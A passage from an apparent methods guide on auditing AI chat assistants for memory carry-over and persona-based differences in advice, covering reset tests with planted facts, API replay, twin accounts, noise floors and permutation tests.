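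Experiments on open systems show that a deleted fact can survive in a summary. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, gave a small open model an external memory, stored a secret code there and had the software write a summary. They then deleted the original message but left the summary. A single question recovered the secret about two thirds of the time, but recovered nothing from a matched copy that had never received the secret. When they also deleted every summary that had drawn on the message and rebuilt it from the remaining records, recovery fell to zero in their tests.

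Saleh and colleagues left the summary in place on purpose, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for ChatGPT. But the never-exposed copy makes the cause clear, which the commercial tests cannot do. In another experiment, the memory held only the separate parts of a code and a rule for combining them. Three models reassembled the exact code in 62–99% of cases, even though searching a memory page for the original wording would not have found it.

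Information can also survive in other material. *MemLeak* (2026) describes a research system that stores both text and images. Deleting the records linked to a fact cut leakage from 48.7% to 12.0%, and most of the remaining leakage came from images that still hinted at the fact. Leakage fell to 2.0% after another model searched for and removed these images.

### Checking a reset with a planted fact

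Since these results may not hold for another plan or another month, auditors should test the reset they intend to use. They can plant a harmless, invented fact, reset the account and check whether the fact comes back. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) uses a random token hidden in one of the user's messages. In a chat app, a more natural fact is better, because the system may not save a random string.

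Suppose the fact is that the user has a rabbit named Vostrimble. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Mention the rabbit in the way a test question would, for instance "Vostrimble, my rabbit, is off her hay. What should I try?" Avoid "remember that", which may make the system more likely to save the fact. In the tests by Jarin and colleagues, such phrases raised the share of details that Copilot stored from 39.8% to 65.1%.
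2. On some of the accounts, skip the reset and ask for the rabbit's name in a new conversation. If the system cannot recall it even there, the check cannot tell whether the reset works.
3. Reset the other accounts and ask them the same thing.
4. Ask some accounts that have never mentioned a rabbit.
5. Search the full text of every answer for "Vostrimble".

A harmless fact, such as the name of a user's rabbit, is also more practical because the assistant has little reason to withhold it. When Jarin and colleagues used indirect or manipulative questions, the assistants cited a privacy or safety policy in 31.3% of answers about identifiers such as passport numbers, but in only 4.8% of answers about preferences.

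An audit with a seeded history needs two planted facts. The auditor could put the rabbit in the seeded history and a boat named Quennelby in a test question. After a successful reset, the system should still be able to answer questions about the rabbit but not about the boat. If it can't answer either, the reset has also removed the seeded history.

If "Vostrimble" appears after the reset, and never on accounts that weren't told about the rabbit, the reset has failed. If the name doesn't appear, that is much weaker evidence that the reset worked, because the system may have kept the fact without using it. For example, Jarin and colleagues found that Copilot did not give a user's age when asked for it directly, but did when given a task that required it. The auditor should therefore also use a separate account to request something that needs the name, such as a birthday card for the rabbit.

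The memory page cannot confirm that a reset worked either, because it does not list everything ChatGPT has retained. After ordinary chats, the page showed 39.8% of the invented details. ChatGPT revealed 71.1% when asked about each one directly, but only 31.3% when asked "What do you remember about me?"

A scoring error can hide a leak. Saleh and colleagues found that some models had put the correct secret in the wrong field of a structured answer. The scoring program did not check that field, so it recorded a failure. Auditors can avoid this error by searching the full text of the answer.

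A test with too few accounts can also miss a leak. Suppose a fact that survives the reset appears in one answer in five. If ten accounts all still held the fact and each gave one answer, there would be about an 11% chance that none of the answers revealed it, and the auditor would wrongly pass the reset. If the fact appears in none of the answers from thirty accounts, the auditor can be 95% confident that the leak rate for that question is below about 10%.

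Checking whether a reset worked can also undo it. If the assistant replies "Your rabbit is Vostrimble", the system may save the name again from the new conversation. Saleh and colleagues measured this re-saving separately from the leak, because a system can reveal a fact without storing it again. An auditor can avoid the problem by asking in a chat that can read memory but not add to it, or by no longer using the account after the check.

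Planting a fact only tests whether the system can repeat it. A question about burnout might make later career advice more cautious even if the assistant could not repeat the question. The auditor can test for this by running the burnout experiment from the previous section with a reset in place of the wait, then checking whether answers to the "burnout" accounts still mention exhaustion more often than answers to the "tides" accounts.

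### Replaying one history many times

An auditor using the API can avoid most of these problems by never adding the test questions to the history. As Ohrimenko explains, a language model has no lasting state of its own, so it cannot use a test question that the auditor leaves out of the request.

The auditor first runs the seeded conversation and saves it to a file, including the model's replies. Suppose the file contains ten messages from a pregnant user and ten replies. For each test question, the auditor copies the file, adds the question at the end, sends the copy as one request and records the answer without adding it to the original file. In an audit with 120 questions, the model therefore answers each one without seeing the other 119 or its answers to them.

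In the notation used earlier, the auditor measures Y(q, a, 0, c, t) for every question q with the same conversation c. The auditor doesn't need a washout interval, and the order of the questions matters only if the model changes over time. Sending the requests close together reduces that problem. To average out random wording, the auditor could send each of the 120 requests 20 times, for a total of 2,400 requests. Each request includes the full history, so if the history is 10,000 tokens long, the auditor pays for the model to read 24 million tokens of history.

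Search auditors could not reset an account between test questions because Google kept each account's history on its own servers. An auditor could add to that history but could not copy the account or return it to an exact earlier state. Hannák and colleagues could run the same searches on several accounts, but they still had to run the test questions on each account one after another.

Replay also makes it easy to change one thing. The auditor can replace "I'm a nurse on a hospital ward" with "I'm an accountant at a hospital", keep every other word the same and send both versions at the same moment. Real conversations would soon diverge because the model would answer the nurse and the accountant differently, but in a replay the auditor can keep the later replies identical. This isolates the effect of one message but excludes any effect it would have had through those replies. To measure the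 total effect, the auditor has to let the model generate its own replies to each version.

A fixed history is also only one of the conversations that could have happened, and every copy repeats the same chance replies from the model. The auditor should record the seeded conversation several times, perhaps ten, and put each test question to every version. Recording them again after a model update is worthwhile, since the new model might reply differently.

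The method works well for conversation context but less well for stored memory. Jarin and colleagues automated the web apps because the providers' APIs did not include long-term memory. An auditor can paste "User is pregnant" into an API request, but has to guess how the app would word the note, where the note would go and whether the app would select it for that question. Researchers who run their own system can copy the memory too, but outside auditors cannot do this with a ChatGPT account. Saleh and colleagues, for example, split one memory state into three branches that differed only in whether the model could write a recovered secret back.

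### The price of using the API

A replay tests the model through the API, but most people use the app. Wang and colleagues compared the two routes in 2026 and give the best estimate of how much this matters. They tested two ChatGPT, three Claude and two Gemini systems on nine benchmarks (standard sets of questions). Six covered general abilities such as mathematics and science. The others measured social bias, specialist knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They did five runs through each route and collected about 102,000 answers in total.

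Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app, but the gap varied widely. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in the app on a test of working out what a sentence refers to. But GPT-5.3 Instant scored three points higher in the app on a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a story. The gap was statistically significant in 42 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark.

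The app was also less consistent. Wang and colleagues measured test-retest agreement, the probability that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong. It averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the app, so pairs of runs disagreed 3.1% of the time through the API and 5.2% in the app. An auditor who used the API figure for the app would underestimate the app's noise by about 40%.

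Adjusting the API settings did not reproduce the app's behavior. Changing the random sampling settings did not significantly change accuracy in any of eight tests. Adding the circulated versions of the apps' hidden instructions brought consistency close to the app's level, but in one case it widened the accuracy gap. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.3% on the story test in the app and 88.3% through the API, but 63.0% through the API with the added instructions.

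A gap in accuracy between the app and the API does not necessarily distort an audit of different treatment. If the app made answers to men and women worse by the same amount, the gap would cancel out when the auditor compared the two groups. But the app might also change how the model responds to a name or an occupation, and this study cannot show whether it does, because its accounts did not represent invented users. An auditor can use replay for the full set of questions and repeat a sample in the app, with a new account for each question. If the difference between groups is similar in both, the API result is more likely to describe the app accurately.

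### How clean were the app's answers?

To compare the routes fairly, Wang and colleagues had to keep one question from affecting the next in the app. They switched off memory, opened a new chat for every question and, where they could, disabled tools such as web search. They also deleted the stored conversations at the start of each run, gave every browser session its own profile and spread the five runs over several accounts. For each question, the software waited until every session was ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds.

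According to the main text, each question had a fresh browser with no lasting cookies, but according to an appendix, browser profiles persisted within a run to keep the accounts logged in. If the appendix is right, a provider could have linked the questions through cookies, though it could have done that through the account anyway.

They also tested whether the choice of account mattered by asking the 200 social-bias questions three times from each of three accounts with the same provider and plan. On Claude and Gemini, the accounts' scores were within about a point of one another. On ChatGPT Instant, they were 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the three-point spread is almost as large as the average gap between the app and the API. An auditor who replaces an account between questions should not assume the new one will behave exactly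 like the old one.

In a further check relevant to carry-over, Wang and colleagues reran the social-bias questions in the app, sending each in a fresh request as a separate conversation. Claude Haiku scored 83.1%, compared with 84.0% in the main experiment, and ChatGPT Instant scored 93.7%, compared with 93.9%. Neither difference was significant.

How to interpret this result depends on how the main experiment was run, which Wang and colleagues describe in two conflicting ways. In the main text, they write that every question had a fresh chat with no earlier turns. In the appendix on this check, they write that the main runs sent all 200 questions in sequence in one browser session, so that later questions "arrive with conversation history". If the appendix is right, the check compared questions that followed up to 199 others with questions that followed none, and found little carry-over.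 If the main text is right, both versions used fresh chats, so their similar scores are not evidence about carry-over.

Even on the first reading, the result would not rule out a modest effect. For Claude Haiku, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a drop of nearly five points to a rise of about three. The questions were also multiple-choice with a correct answer, so an earlier question had less room to influence the reply than it would if the user were asking for advice. A clearer test would ask the app the same open-ended questions twice, once in a single long conversation and once in separate ones, and compare the advice.

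## Control and twin accounts

Two accounts reset to the same state may still get different answers to the same question because of random wording, an A/B test or a difference between servers. If an assistant gives a man's account and a woman's account different advice, the auditor needs to know how much its advice to two women's accounts would have differed.

### Running one configuration twice

Hannák and colleagues measured this by creating one more account than they had values to test. In their gender experiment, the extra account was a second female one. They compared every other account with the extra account. If the male account's results differed from the extra account's no more than the first female account's did, there was no sign that the search engine personalised results by gender.

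The second female account was called the "control account". A control usually lacks the feature under test, but this account had a gender, as the others did, so "twin" describes it better. An audit with a seeded history needs both a control and a twin. On each search engine in the 30-day search history experiment, the two unseeded accounts were controls for the seeded ones and twins of each other.

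Hannák and colleagues borrowed parts of their method from research on online ads. In *Challenges in Measuring Online Advertising Systems*, Guha, Cheng and Francis looked for measures that would work despite the heavy noise in advertising. According to *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, they compared two browsers with the same profile and a third with a different one, and used the difference between the matching pair to measure the normal turnover of ads. They found that a profile of a gay man received many more ads for nursing schools. Without the matching pair, this unexpected difference would have been hard to tell from normal turnover.

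In their study of real users, Hannák and colleagues called the difference between their two nearly empty accounts the "noise floor", and subtracted it for each query as well as overall. On Google, the most personalised queries were "gap" and "hollister", two clothing chains, and the least personalised was "what is gout". Auditors of chat systems also need a noise floor for each question, because repeated answers to "What should I read next?" vary more than repeated answers to "What is the capital of Peru?"

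A single pair of twin accounts can still mislead an auditor. Suppose a search engine is testing two versions of its ranking, each on half of its users. There is a one in four chance that both female accounts get the same version and the male account gets the other. The twins would then get the same results every day while the male account got different ones, so the auditor would attribute the difference to gender. Running more queries on the same accounts would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion.

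### Reducing the noise

Besides running the accounts in lock-step, Hannák and colleagues tried to reduce the noise from data centres and location. Requests to google.com can go to any of several data centres, so they changed a file on their computer to send every request to one fixed address. They ran all the browsers on that computer but gave each its own IP address from a single block of 256, so that Google would place every account in the same area.

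Running accounts in lock-step and on a shared network also works for chat apps. Using a fixed server address is less useful, because the address may determine only where a request enters the provider's network, and the provider then chooses the machine. The auditor therefore has to treat differences between servers as noise and average over several accounts. These accounts should have the same plan, country, settings and creation date. The auditor should create them all before randomly assigning which will present as men and which as women. Otherwise, if a feature reached older accounts first, its effect could look like a gender difference.

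### Comparing two lists

Hannák and colleagues compared lists of search results using the Jaccard index to measure shared results and Kendall's tau to measure order. If two lists of four pages share three, they contain five distinct pages, so their Jaccard index is 3/5, or 0.6.

For lists in the orders A, B, C and A, C, B, Kendall's tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, because two of the three pairs of results are in the same order and one is reversed. Lists in opposite orders score −1. When a page appears on only one list, the auditor has to decide whether to leave it out or treat it some other way.

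A measure is useful only when compared with its noise floor. Accounts searching Google from different US states had an average Jaccard index of 0.91, meaning they shared about 9.5 results out of ten. Two matching browsers in the pilot test averaged 0.998, so location clearly mattered. For the order of results, Hannák and colleagues report an average tau of 2.12 on Google and 1.94 on Bing. These cannot be correct tau values, since tau never exceeds 1, but they may be counts of reordered results.

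### Three ChatGPT accounts with political views

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT answers people differently when it can infer their politics. They invented two American voters, a Republican and a Democrat, neither of whom named a party. The Republican put gun rights before gun control, thought abortion should be illegal, opposed diversity programmes and was concerned about vaccination. The Democrat held the opposite views.

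The researchers created three new ChatGPT accounts. Two had memory switched on, one for each voter. They used the third, which had memory off, for a neutral user with no stated views and for a second version of each voter, whose views they typed into the custom instructions.

The researchers repeated the statements of the views up to ten times, but ChatGPT saved nothing to memory, so they discussed the subjects with it instead. It saved the Democrat's view of abortion after eight messages, which included reasons and answers to ChatGPT's questions. It then saved the views on diversity programmes and gun control as soon as the researchers stated them in new chats.

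The Republican's account took more work. ChatGPT saved no memories from 11 messages about gun rights. It also saved none from 20 messages against diversity programmes and 10 about vaccination, which it answered with counterarguments. The researchers then wrote "Remember that I oppose DEI programs" and made a similar request about vaccination, and ChatGPT saved both.

The two accounts therefore differed in more than their views. The Republican's history contained about 30 messages on subjects where ChatGPT had argued back, and the two accounts' saved memories came from different kinds of conversation. If ChatGPT drew on past chats as well as saved memories, those arguments could have affected its later answers.

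The researchers then asked eight questions, each in a new chat. Some answers closely fitted the voter. Asked how to improve America, ChatGPT recommended finishing border barriers to the Republican with custom instructions, and automatic voter registration to the Democrat. Asked how to improve the world, it suggested church programmes and secure borders to the same Republican. With memory, the differences were subtler. ChatGPT advised both voters to improve education, but it stressed national history and American values to the Republican, and affordable college and underserved areas to the Democrat.

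These examples are good evidence that custom instructions affected the advice, because a neutral user is unlikely to be recommended church programmes by chance. The researchers could have checked this by asking the neutral account the same question 20 times.

### The missing twin

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also calculated a Jaccard index for the words in each pair of answers. These are some of the averages over the eight questions:

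| Pair of users | Word overlap |
|---|---|
| Democrat (memory) and neutral | 0.31 |
| Republican (memory) and neutral | 0.25 |
| Democrat (memory) and Republican (memory) | 0.24 |
| Democrat (instructions) and neutral | 0.32 |
| Republican (instructions) and neutral | 0.26 |
| Democrat (memory) and Democrat (instructions) | 0.30 |
| Republican (memory) and Republican (instructions) | 0.23 |

The study found that the neutral account's answers were closest to the Democrat's, and presented this as support for earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left. But it had no second neutral account, so nobody knows how much the answers would overlap between two accounts with no political difference.

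The published figures fit three possible scores for a neutral twin against the neutral account. A score of 0.32 would mean that the Democrat's views made almost no difference to the wording and the Republican's made some. A score of 0.50 would mean that both voters' views changed the wording a great deal. A score of 0.25 would mean that the overlap of 0.24 between the two voters was about what chance produces.

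The two Republicans in the table held the same views, yet the wording of their answers overlapped less than that of the Republican and the Democrat who both used memory. The two Republicans were not twins, because one used memory and the other used instructions. Still, if politics were the main influence on word overlap, their answers should have been among the most similar pairs.

With memory, the Democrat's overlap with the neutral user was 0.06 higher on average than the Republican's. About three quarters of that gap comes from two questions, one about improving America and one about improving the world. On the America question, the Republican got short paragraphs, while the Democrat and the neutral user both got bullet points under headings such as "Why it Matters", which added to the words their answers shared. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have introduced a new style of answer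 to the accounts at different times. With only one memory account per voter, they could not separate the effect of such a rollout from the effect of politics.

They repeated two questions, about news and scientific developments, on a second day. The same user mostly got different news stories, so the noise was high for at least that question, though some of the change may have come from asking on different days.

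Asking the neutral account every question twice at the same time would have shown how much its answers vary by chance. A second neutral account would also have shown how much answers vary between accounts. The voter accounts needed twins too, because a seeded account's answers can vary more than an empty one's if ChatGPT uses a memory in some answers and not in others.

A seeded twin is harder to make in chat than in search because two accounts that send the same messages may end up with different saved notes. If the auditor wants to measure the effect of a realistic history, those differences are part of the noise and should be left in place. To measure the effect of one particular note, the auditor should make the notes in the two accounts match word for word.

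### Measures for text

Word overlap is a crude way to compare advice. "Raise taxes on carbon" and "Cut taxes on carbon" share three of five distinct words and score 0.6, although they recommend opposite policies. "Buy a smaller car" and "Get a more compact vehicle" give nearly the same advice but share only the word "a" and score 0.125. A difference in length also limits the score. If one answer has 100 distinct words and the other 200, the index cannot exceed 0.5, even if the longer answer contains every word of the shorter one.

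A common alternative is to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) bases its test on such similarity scores. The two sentences about cars would probably score as similar, but the test can detect only differences that affect the scores. Sentences for and against a carbon tax may still score as similar because they concern the same subject.

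When auditors know what they are looking for, they can score it directly, for example by counting the answers that recommend stricter border control. They can also extract items from the text and compare them as they would compare search results. For example, they could treat the three things ChatGPT would do to improve America as a list of three policies, which would remove the effect of headings and writing style.

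### Asking the same question many times

One comparison between twin accounts is informative for a search engine, which gives both nearly the same list. A chat system can answer the same question in many ways, so the auditor has to ask it several times from each account to learn which answers are common.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measured this variation for GPT-5 mini. The researchers gave the model descriptions of 1,000 people and had it answer 15 questions three times as each person, for a total of 45,000 answers. Each request had no history, so differences between the three answers came from the model and not from earlier questions. Three repetitions are enough to estimate the average noise across 1,000 people, but far too few to estimate the noise for any one of them.

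*Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) measured a noise floor by repeating each request. The researchers, who work at a company called Unusual, asked models for product recommendations through the API. Each request began with a sentence about the buyer, such as the founder of a small firm or a manager at a large one. They ran each combination of buyer, question and model ten times and collected the recommended brands.

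With one version of GPT-5.4 mini, the brands recommended to two different buyers had an average Jaccard index of 0.35. When the researchers split the ten runs for the same buyer into two halves, the two halves had an average index of 0.47, so most of the difference would have appeared without any change of buyer. Across the three model configurations, the index was 0.42 to 0.51 for the same buyer and 0.22 to 0.35 for different buyers. The gap was statistically significant in all three, though one result was based on only four questions.

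The two scores are not quite comparable because the researchers compared brands from five runs with brands from another five for the same buyer, but used all ten runs for each buyer when comparing different buyers. More runs usually give a more complete and stable list, so a noise floor based on ten runs would probably have been higher than 0.47, and the effect of the buyer would have been larger than reported. An auditor should use the same number of answers when comparing twin accounts as when comparing different users.

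Repetition can also make irrelevant differences statistically significant. Acharyya and Priebe (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, point out that models are so sensitive to wording that an ordinary test can find different distributions of answers to two questions that mean the same thing. In the political study, the Democrat's saved note on abortion was three sentences long. With enough repetitions, a test might detect the effect of such a note's length and style even if its opinion made no difference. It would help to seed several accounts with each opinion, worded differently in each account. If answers then differ as much between accounts with the same opinion as between accounts with opposite opinions, the wording could explain the result.

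### Why more questions cannot replace more accounts

Repeating a question averages out the randomness in an account's answers but not the differences between accounts. Wang and colleagues, for example, found a three-point spread between the scores of three ChatGPT accounts on the same plan.

In an illustrative audit, the auditor scores each answer 100 if it recommends seeing a doctor and 0 if not. The answer spread, meaning the standard deviation of individual answers around their account's average, is 40 points, as it would be if about 20% of answers recommended a doctor. The account spread, the standard deviation of the accounts' true averages within a group, is 2 points. For two groups, the standard error of the difference is:

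**Standard error = √[(2/k) × (account spread² + answer spread²/n)]**

Here k is the number of accounts in each group and n is the number of questions per account. With five accounts per group and 200 questions per account, the standard error is √[(2/5) × (4 + 8)], or about 2.2 points. The table shows how the standard error changes when the auditor adds questions or accounts.

| Accounts per group | Questions per account | Standard error |
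|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.4 points |
| 5 | Unlimited | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 200 | 1.1 points |
| 50 | 200 | 0.7 points |

With five accounts per group, the standard error stays above about 1.3 points however many questions the auditor asks, so the auditor cannot reliably detect a difference smaller than about four points. Asking 200 questions from each of 50 accounts produces as many answers as asking 2,000 from each of five, but it halves the standard error.

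An auditor who ignored the accounts and treated all 10,000 answers in each group as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.6 instead of 1.4. A difference of 1.4 points would then look statistically significant, although chance produces one that large about a third of the time. With one account per group, as in the political study, the auditor cannot estimate the spread between accounts.

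Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a planned trial of support for new mothers, with 20 teams of midwives in each group. The researchers wanted to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. If women with the same team were slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.005, 22 women per team would be enough. If the correlation were 0.07, the smallest rise they could reliably detect would be 12 percentage points, however many women each team recruited.

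In their audit of X, Morosini and colleagues measured how much the algorithmic feed amplified certain posts. They first averaged each account's daily figures and then averaged the accounts, so that an account active on more days did not count for more.

### Permutation tests

After calculating one average for each account, the auditor can use a permutation test to check whether the groups differ by more than chance would explain. The test assumes that the feature has no effect, so each account would have had the same average whichever group it was in. The auditor then divides the accounts into groups in other ways and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed.

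For example, an auditor randomly picks three of six accounts to seed with Republican views and leaves the other three neutral. The AI system recommends stricter border control in 50%, 55% and 60% of its answers to the Republican accounts, and in 10%, 15% and 20% of its answers to the neutral ones. The averages differ by 40 percentage points. There are 20 ways to divide six accounts into two labelled groups of three. Only the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped give a difference that large, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

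With three accounts in each group, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. In this example, every Republican account scored far above every neutral one, but the result misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Asking each account another thousand questions would not change that. With four accounts in each group, there are 70 ways to divide the accounts and the minimum is 0.03. With five, there are 252 ways and the minimum is 0.008. Trials that randomise whole schools follow a similar rule. *School-Based Sexual and Reproductive Health Services for Prevention of Adolescent Pregnancy*, a trial in Uganda, cites a minimum of four clusters per group.

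The test requires random assignment, but it does not require accounts to be independent of one another. The looser requirement helps because browsers running side by side can affect each other's ads, and accounts on one chat service might affect each other too.

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) introduces AdFisher, a tool that runs such experiments on Google's ads. In one experiment, AdFisher set the gender on Google's ad settings page to male for half of its browsers and female for the other half. All the browsers visited 100 websites about employment and then collected ads from the *Times of India*.

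The researchers could run only ten browsers at a time, so they used 100 blocks of ten. Ads change from hour to hour, and comparing a browser from the first block with one from the last would have added noise, so the permutation test swapped labels only within a block. An auditor with few chat accounts can also run blocks one after the other, using new accounts for each. With three accounts in each group, one block allows 20 ways to assign the labels and two blocks allow 20 × 20 = 400, which lowers the minimum two-sided p-value from 0.10 to 0.005.

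With AdFisher, researchers also don't have to guess in advance how the ads will differ. It trained a program on the ads from 900 browsers to predict whether a browser's gender setting was male or female, then tested it on the remaining 100. The program was right 93% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The ads that best identified male browsers were for a coaching service for jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. The researchers could not tell whether Google or the advertiser was responsible.

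A repeat of the experiment two months later found no significant difference. Showings of the coaching ads had fallen from 2,170 to 48, though all 48 went to male browsers. Another finding held in both May and July, when only browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse saw ads for a rehabilitation centre. The centre's own website was among those visited, so the centre may simply have been advertising to previous visitors.

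In the political study, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu noticed that the Republican's answers used "economy" and "local" more often, and the Democrat's "democracy" and "global". With thousands of words to compare, some will differ in frequency between any two sets of answers. The researchers could have guarded against this by looking for such words in half of a larger set of accounts and then counting them in the other half.

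Auditors can also try out their analysis on twins first. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, the researchers ran ten browsers at a time, 20 times over, and compared five randomly chosen browsers with the other five, although none had visited any special websites. A test with a 5% threshold should find a difference in about one run out of 20, and each of their permutation tests found a difference in exactly one run. A chi-squared test, which counted every ad as a separate observation, found one in 12. An auditor of ChatGPT could divide ten neutral accounts at random into "Republicans" and "Democrats", seed neither group, and check how often the analysis finds a political difference.

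## Whether the same question order for every account cancels carry-over

Waits and resets take time, and some auditors use neither. They ask every account the same questions in the same order and expect carry-over to cancel out when they compare accounts. Juneja and Mitra (2021), in *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, relied on this expectation in part of their audit of Amazon.

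They ran two audits in 2020. The first used no accounts. For 15 days their software ran 48 searches, such as "hpv vaccine", in incognito windows. It closed the window and deleted the cookies after every search to prevent carry-over.

The second audit tested the effect of an account's history, so the researchers could not wipe everything between searches. Each day for a week, 36 accounts built a history around books that promoted health misinformation, debunked it or did neither. Some accounts only searched for the book, and others also clicked on it or added it to the cart. Four more accounts, two controls and their twins, built no such history. All 40 accounts then ran the 48 searches at the same time. Juneja and Mitra did not control for carry-over here because, they wrote, it "affected all the treatment and control accounts equally".

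Auditors who accept this argument can skip the wait between searches. Waiting 20 minutes each time, as Hussein and Eldardiry had done on Amazon, would have added nearly 16 hours to each day's run.

### What the argument assumes

Suppose an auditor asks accounts A and B question 1 and then question 2, and scores the answers to question 2. Call the change that question 1 causes in an account's score the shift. Then:

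**Measured gap = gap when question 2 is asked alone + (shift on A − shift on B)**

If the two shifts are equal, the bracket is zero and the auditor measures the right gap. For that to happen, three things have to be true:

1. Every account has the same history of test questions and answers.
2. That history influences the next answer equally on every account.
3. The influence adds to the effect under test, so that an equal influence changes every score by the same number of points.

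Medical statisticians make the same distinction. Senn (2020) explains in *Testing Times* that carry-over biases the comparison in a crossover trial only if the amount of carry-over differs between the two treatments.

### When it works in search

Search accounts that only send queries can have identical histories, because results do not normally become part of the next query. Carry-over on Google in 2012 also seemed to depend on the queries, not on who sent them, so a man's account and a woman's account that both searched for "test" and then "touring" should both have received pages about the Turing test. Hannák and colleagues found no carry-over to cancel on Bing.

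Even in search, the influence may not simply add to the effect under test. Two accounts might normally share seven of their ten results for a query, a Jaccard index of 0.54. If an earlier query pushes the same three new pages onto both lists, in place of the three results that differed, the lists become identical and the index rises to 1. The earlier query was the same for both accounts, yet it removed the personalisation the auditor was looking for.

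Assuming that the same order cancels carry-over seems to have caused no visible error in Juneja and Mitra's audit of Amazon. When they sorted results by price, customer rating or date, the accounts with a history differed from the controls no more than the controls differed from their twins. Unequal carry-over could have gone unnoticed only if it was no larger than the noise or if it cancelled a real difference. In Amazon's default "featured" order, the controls and their twins seldom matched, so the researchers drew no conclusion about personalisation there.

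Their main finding about history was that accounts that had clicked on books promoting misinformation were recommended more misinformation on their home pages. The software saved each home page before running that day's 48 searches, but searches from earlier days could still have affected it. They probably did not, because the home pages of accounts that had searched for books without clicking on any showed no personalisation. That is better evidence against carry-over than the claim that every account had run the same searches.

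### Identical questions, different histories

Two chat accounts can send identical questions and still have different histories after the first reply, as in the example of Lisbon and Porto. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) measured how quickly repeated conversations diverge. A simulated buyer asked a model for product recommendations over several turns, and the researchers ran each conversation 15 times. The websites the model consulted had an average Jaccard index of 0.39 between runs at the first turn, 0.19 at the second and 0.09 at the fourth. The buyer's messages also varied between runs, so an auditor who sends fixed questions should expect a smaller drop.

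Some of the drift comes from models relying on what they have already written. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. When they revealed the details of a task one message at a time, average performance fell from 90% to 65%, and the gap between a model's best and worst runs grew. The models often guessed at missing details, attempted a full solution too early and then relied on that attempt even after the user had supplied better information.

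*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asked for code to analyse data with one method, and later asked the model to use a different method. The model copied a setting from its earlier code, which caused a bug. With the earlier reply removed from the conversation, it wrote the new code correctly.

Chance differences can start very early in a run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of AI agents fixing software. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the results still varied at temperature zero. Agents have more chances to diverge than a chat does, because they also read the output of the programs they run.

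If histories diverge only by chance, the divergence adds noise but no bias, and the auditor can average over many accounts to reduce it. The problem is worse when the first answer depends on the persona. Suppose an assistant gives a man and a woman different answers about burnout, and each answer then affects its advice about a raise. The auditor finds a gap on both questions and may report two cases of different treatment, although the second may only be a consequence of the first.

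An auditor can give every account the same earlier replies by replaying a fixed history through the API. The histories are then identical, but they may still affect later answers more for some personas than for others.

### The same history can have opposite effects

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested how a model's answer to one yes/no question, such as "Is chess a sport?", affects its answer to a second, such as "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and changed nothing else. Switching that answer changed the probability of a "Yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the 22 open models, and by 71 points in the other.

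Armstrong also tested six models under two standing instructions, one to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a survey and the other to be a helpful assistant. In one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an earlier "Yes" made a later "Yes" more likely in only 12% of question pairs under the survey instruction, but in 81% under the assistant instruction. So the same answer to the same question could make a later "Yes" more likely under one instruction and less likely under the other.

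This is direct evidence against equal shifts, but the case is narrow. In the other five models, similar parts of the network carried the influence under both instructions. A survey respondent and an assistant also differ more than a man and a woman who use the same chat app. An auditor cannot conclude that personas usually reverse carry-over, but should not assume that they leave it unchanged.

Question order can also change the size of a difference researchers want to measure. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked language models about affordable housing at near and far locations, in random order. In all four models, the estimated effect of proximity depended on which question came first. The researchers found no clear shift in the human data, but they did not test whether the models were more sensitive to order than people were.

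Some models may be less affected by question order than others. *CAPE* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo gave stable results on a personality questionnaire whatever the order, while the scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably. All four are old, so an auditor would have to repeat the check on the system under test.

### A false gap

In the first example about burnout, the auditor went wrong by asking the man's and the woman's accounts the same questions in different orders. Suppose the auditor instead uses many accounts and always asks about burnout first. The score is the percentage of answers that advise asking for a raise now.

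| | Raise question alone | After the burnout question | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's accounts | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Women's accounts | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| Gap | 0 | 14 | 14 |

Perhaps the assistant treats overwork as a good argument for higher pay when talking to men, but tells women to rest before they negotiate. The auditor reports that the assistant encourages men to ask for a raise more often than it encourages women, by 14 points. But men and women who asked only about the raise would get the same advice.

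The 14 points would be a finding in an audit of conversations that begin with burnout, but they don't correctly measure how the assistant answers the question about the raise when that question is asked alone.

### A hidden gap

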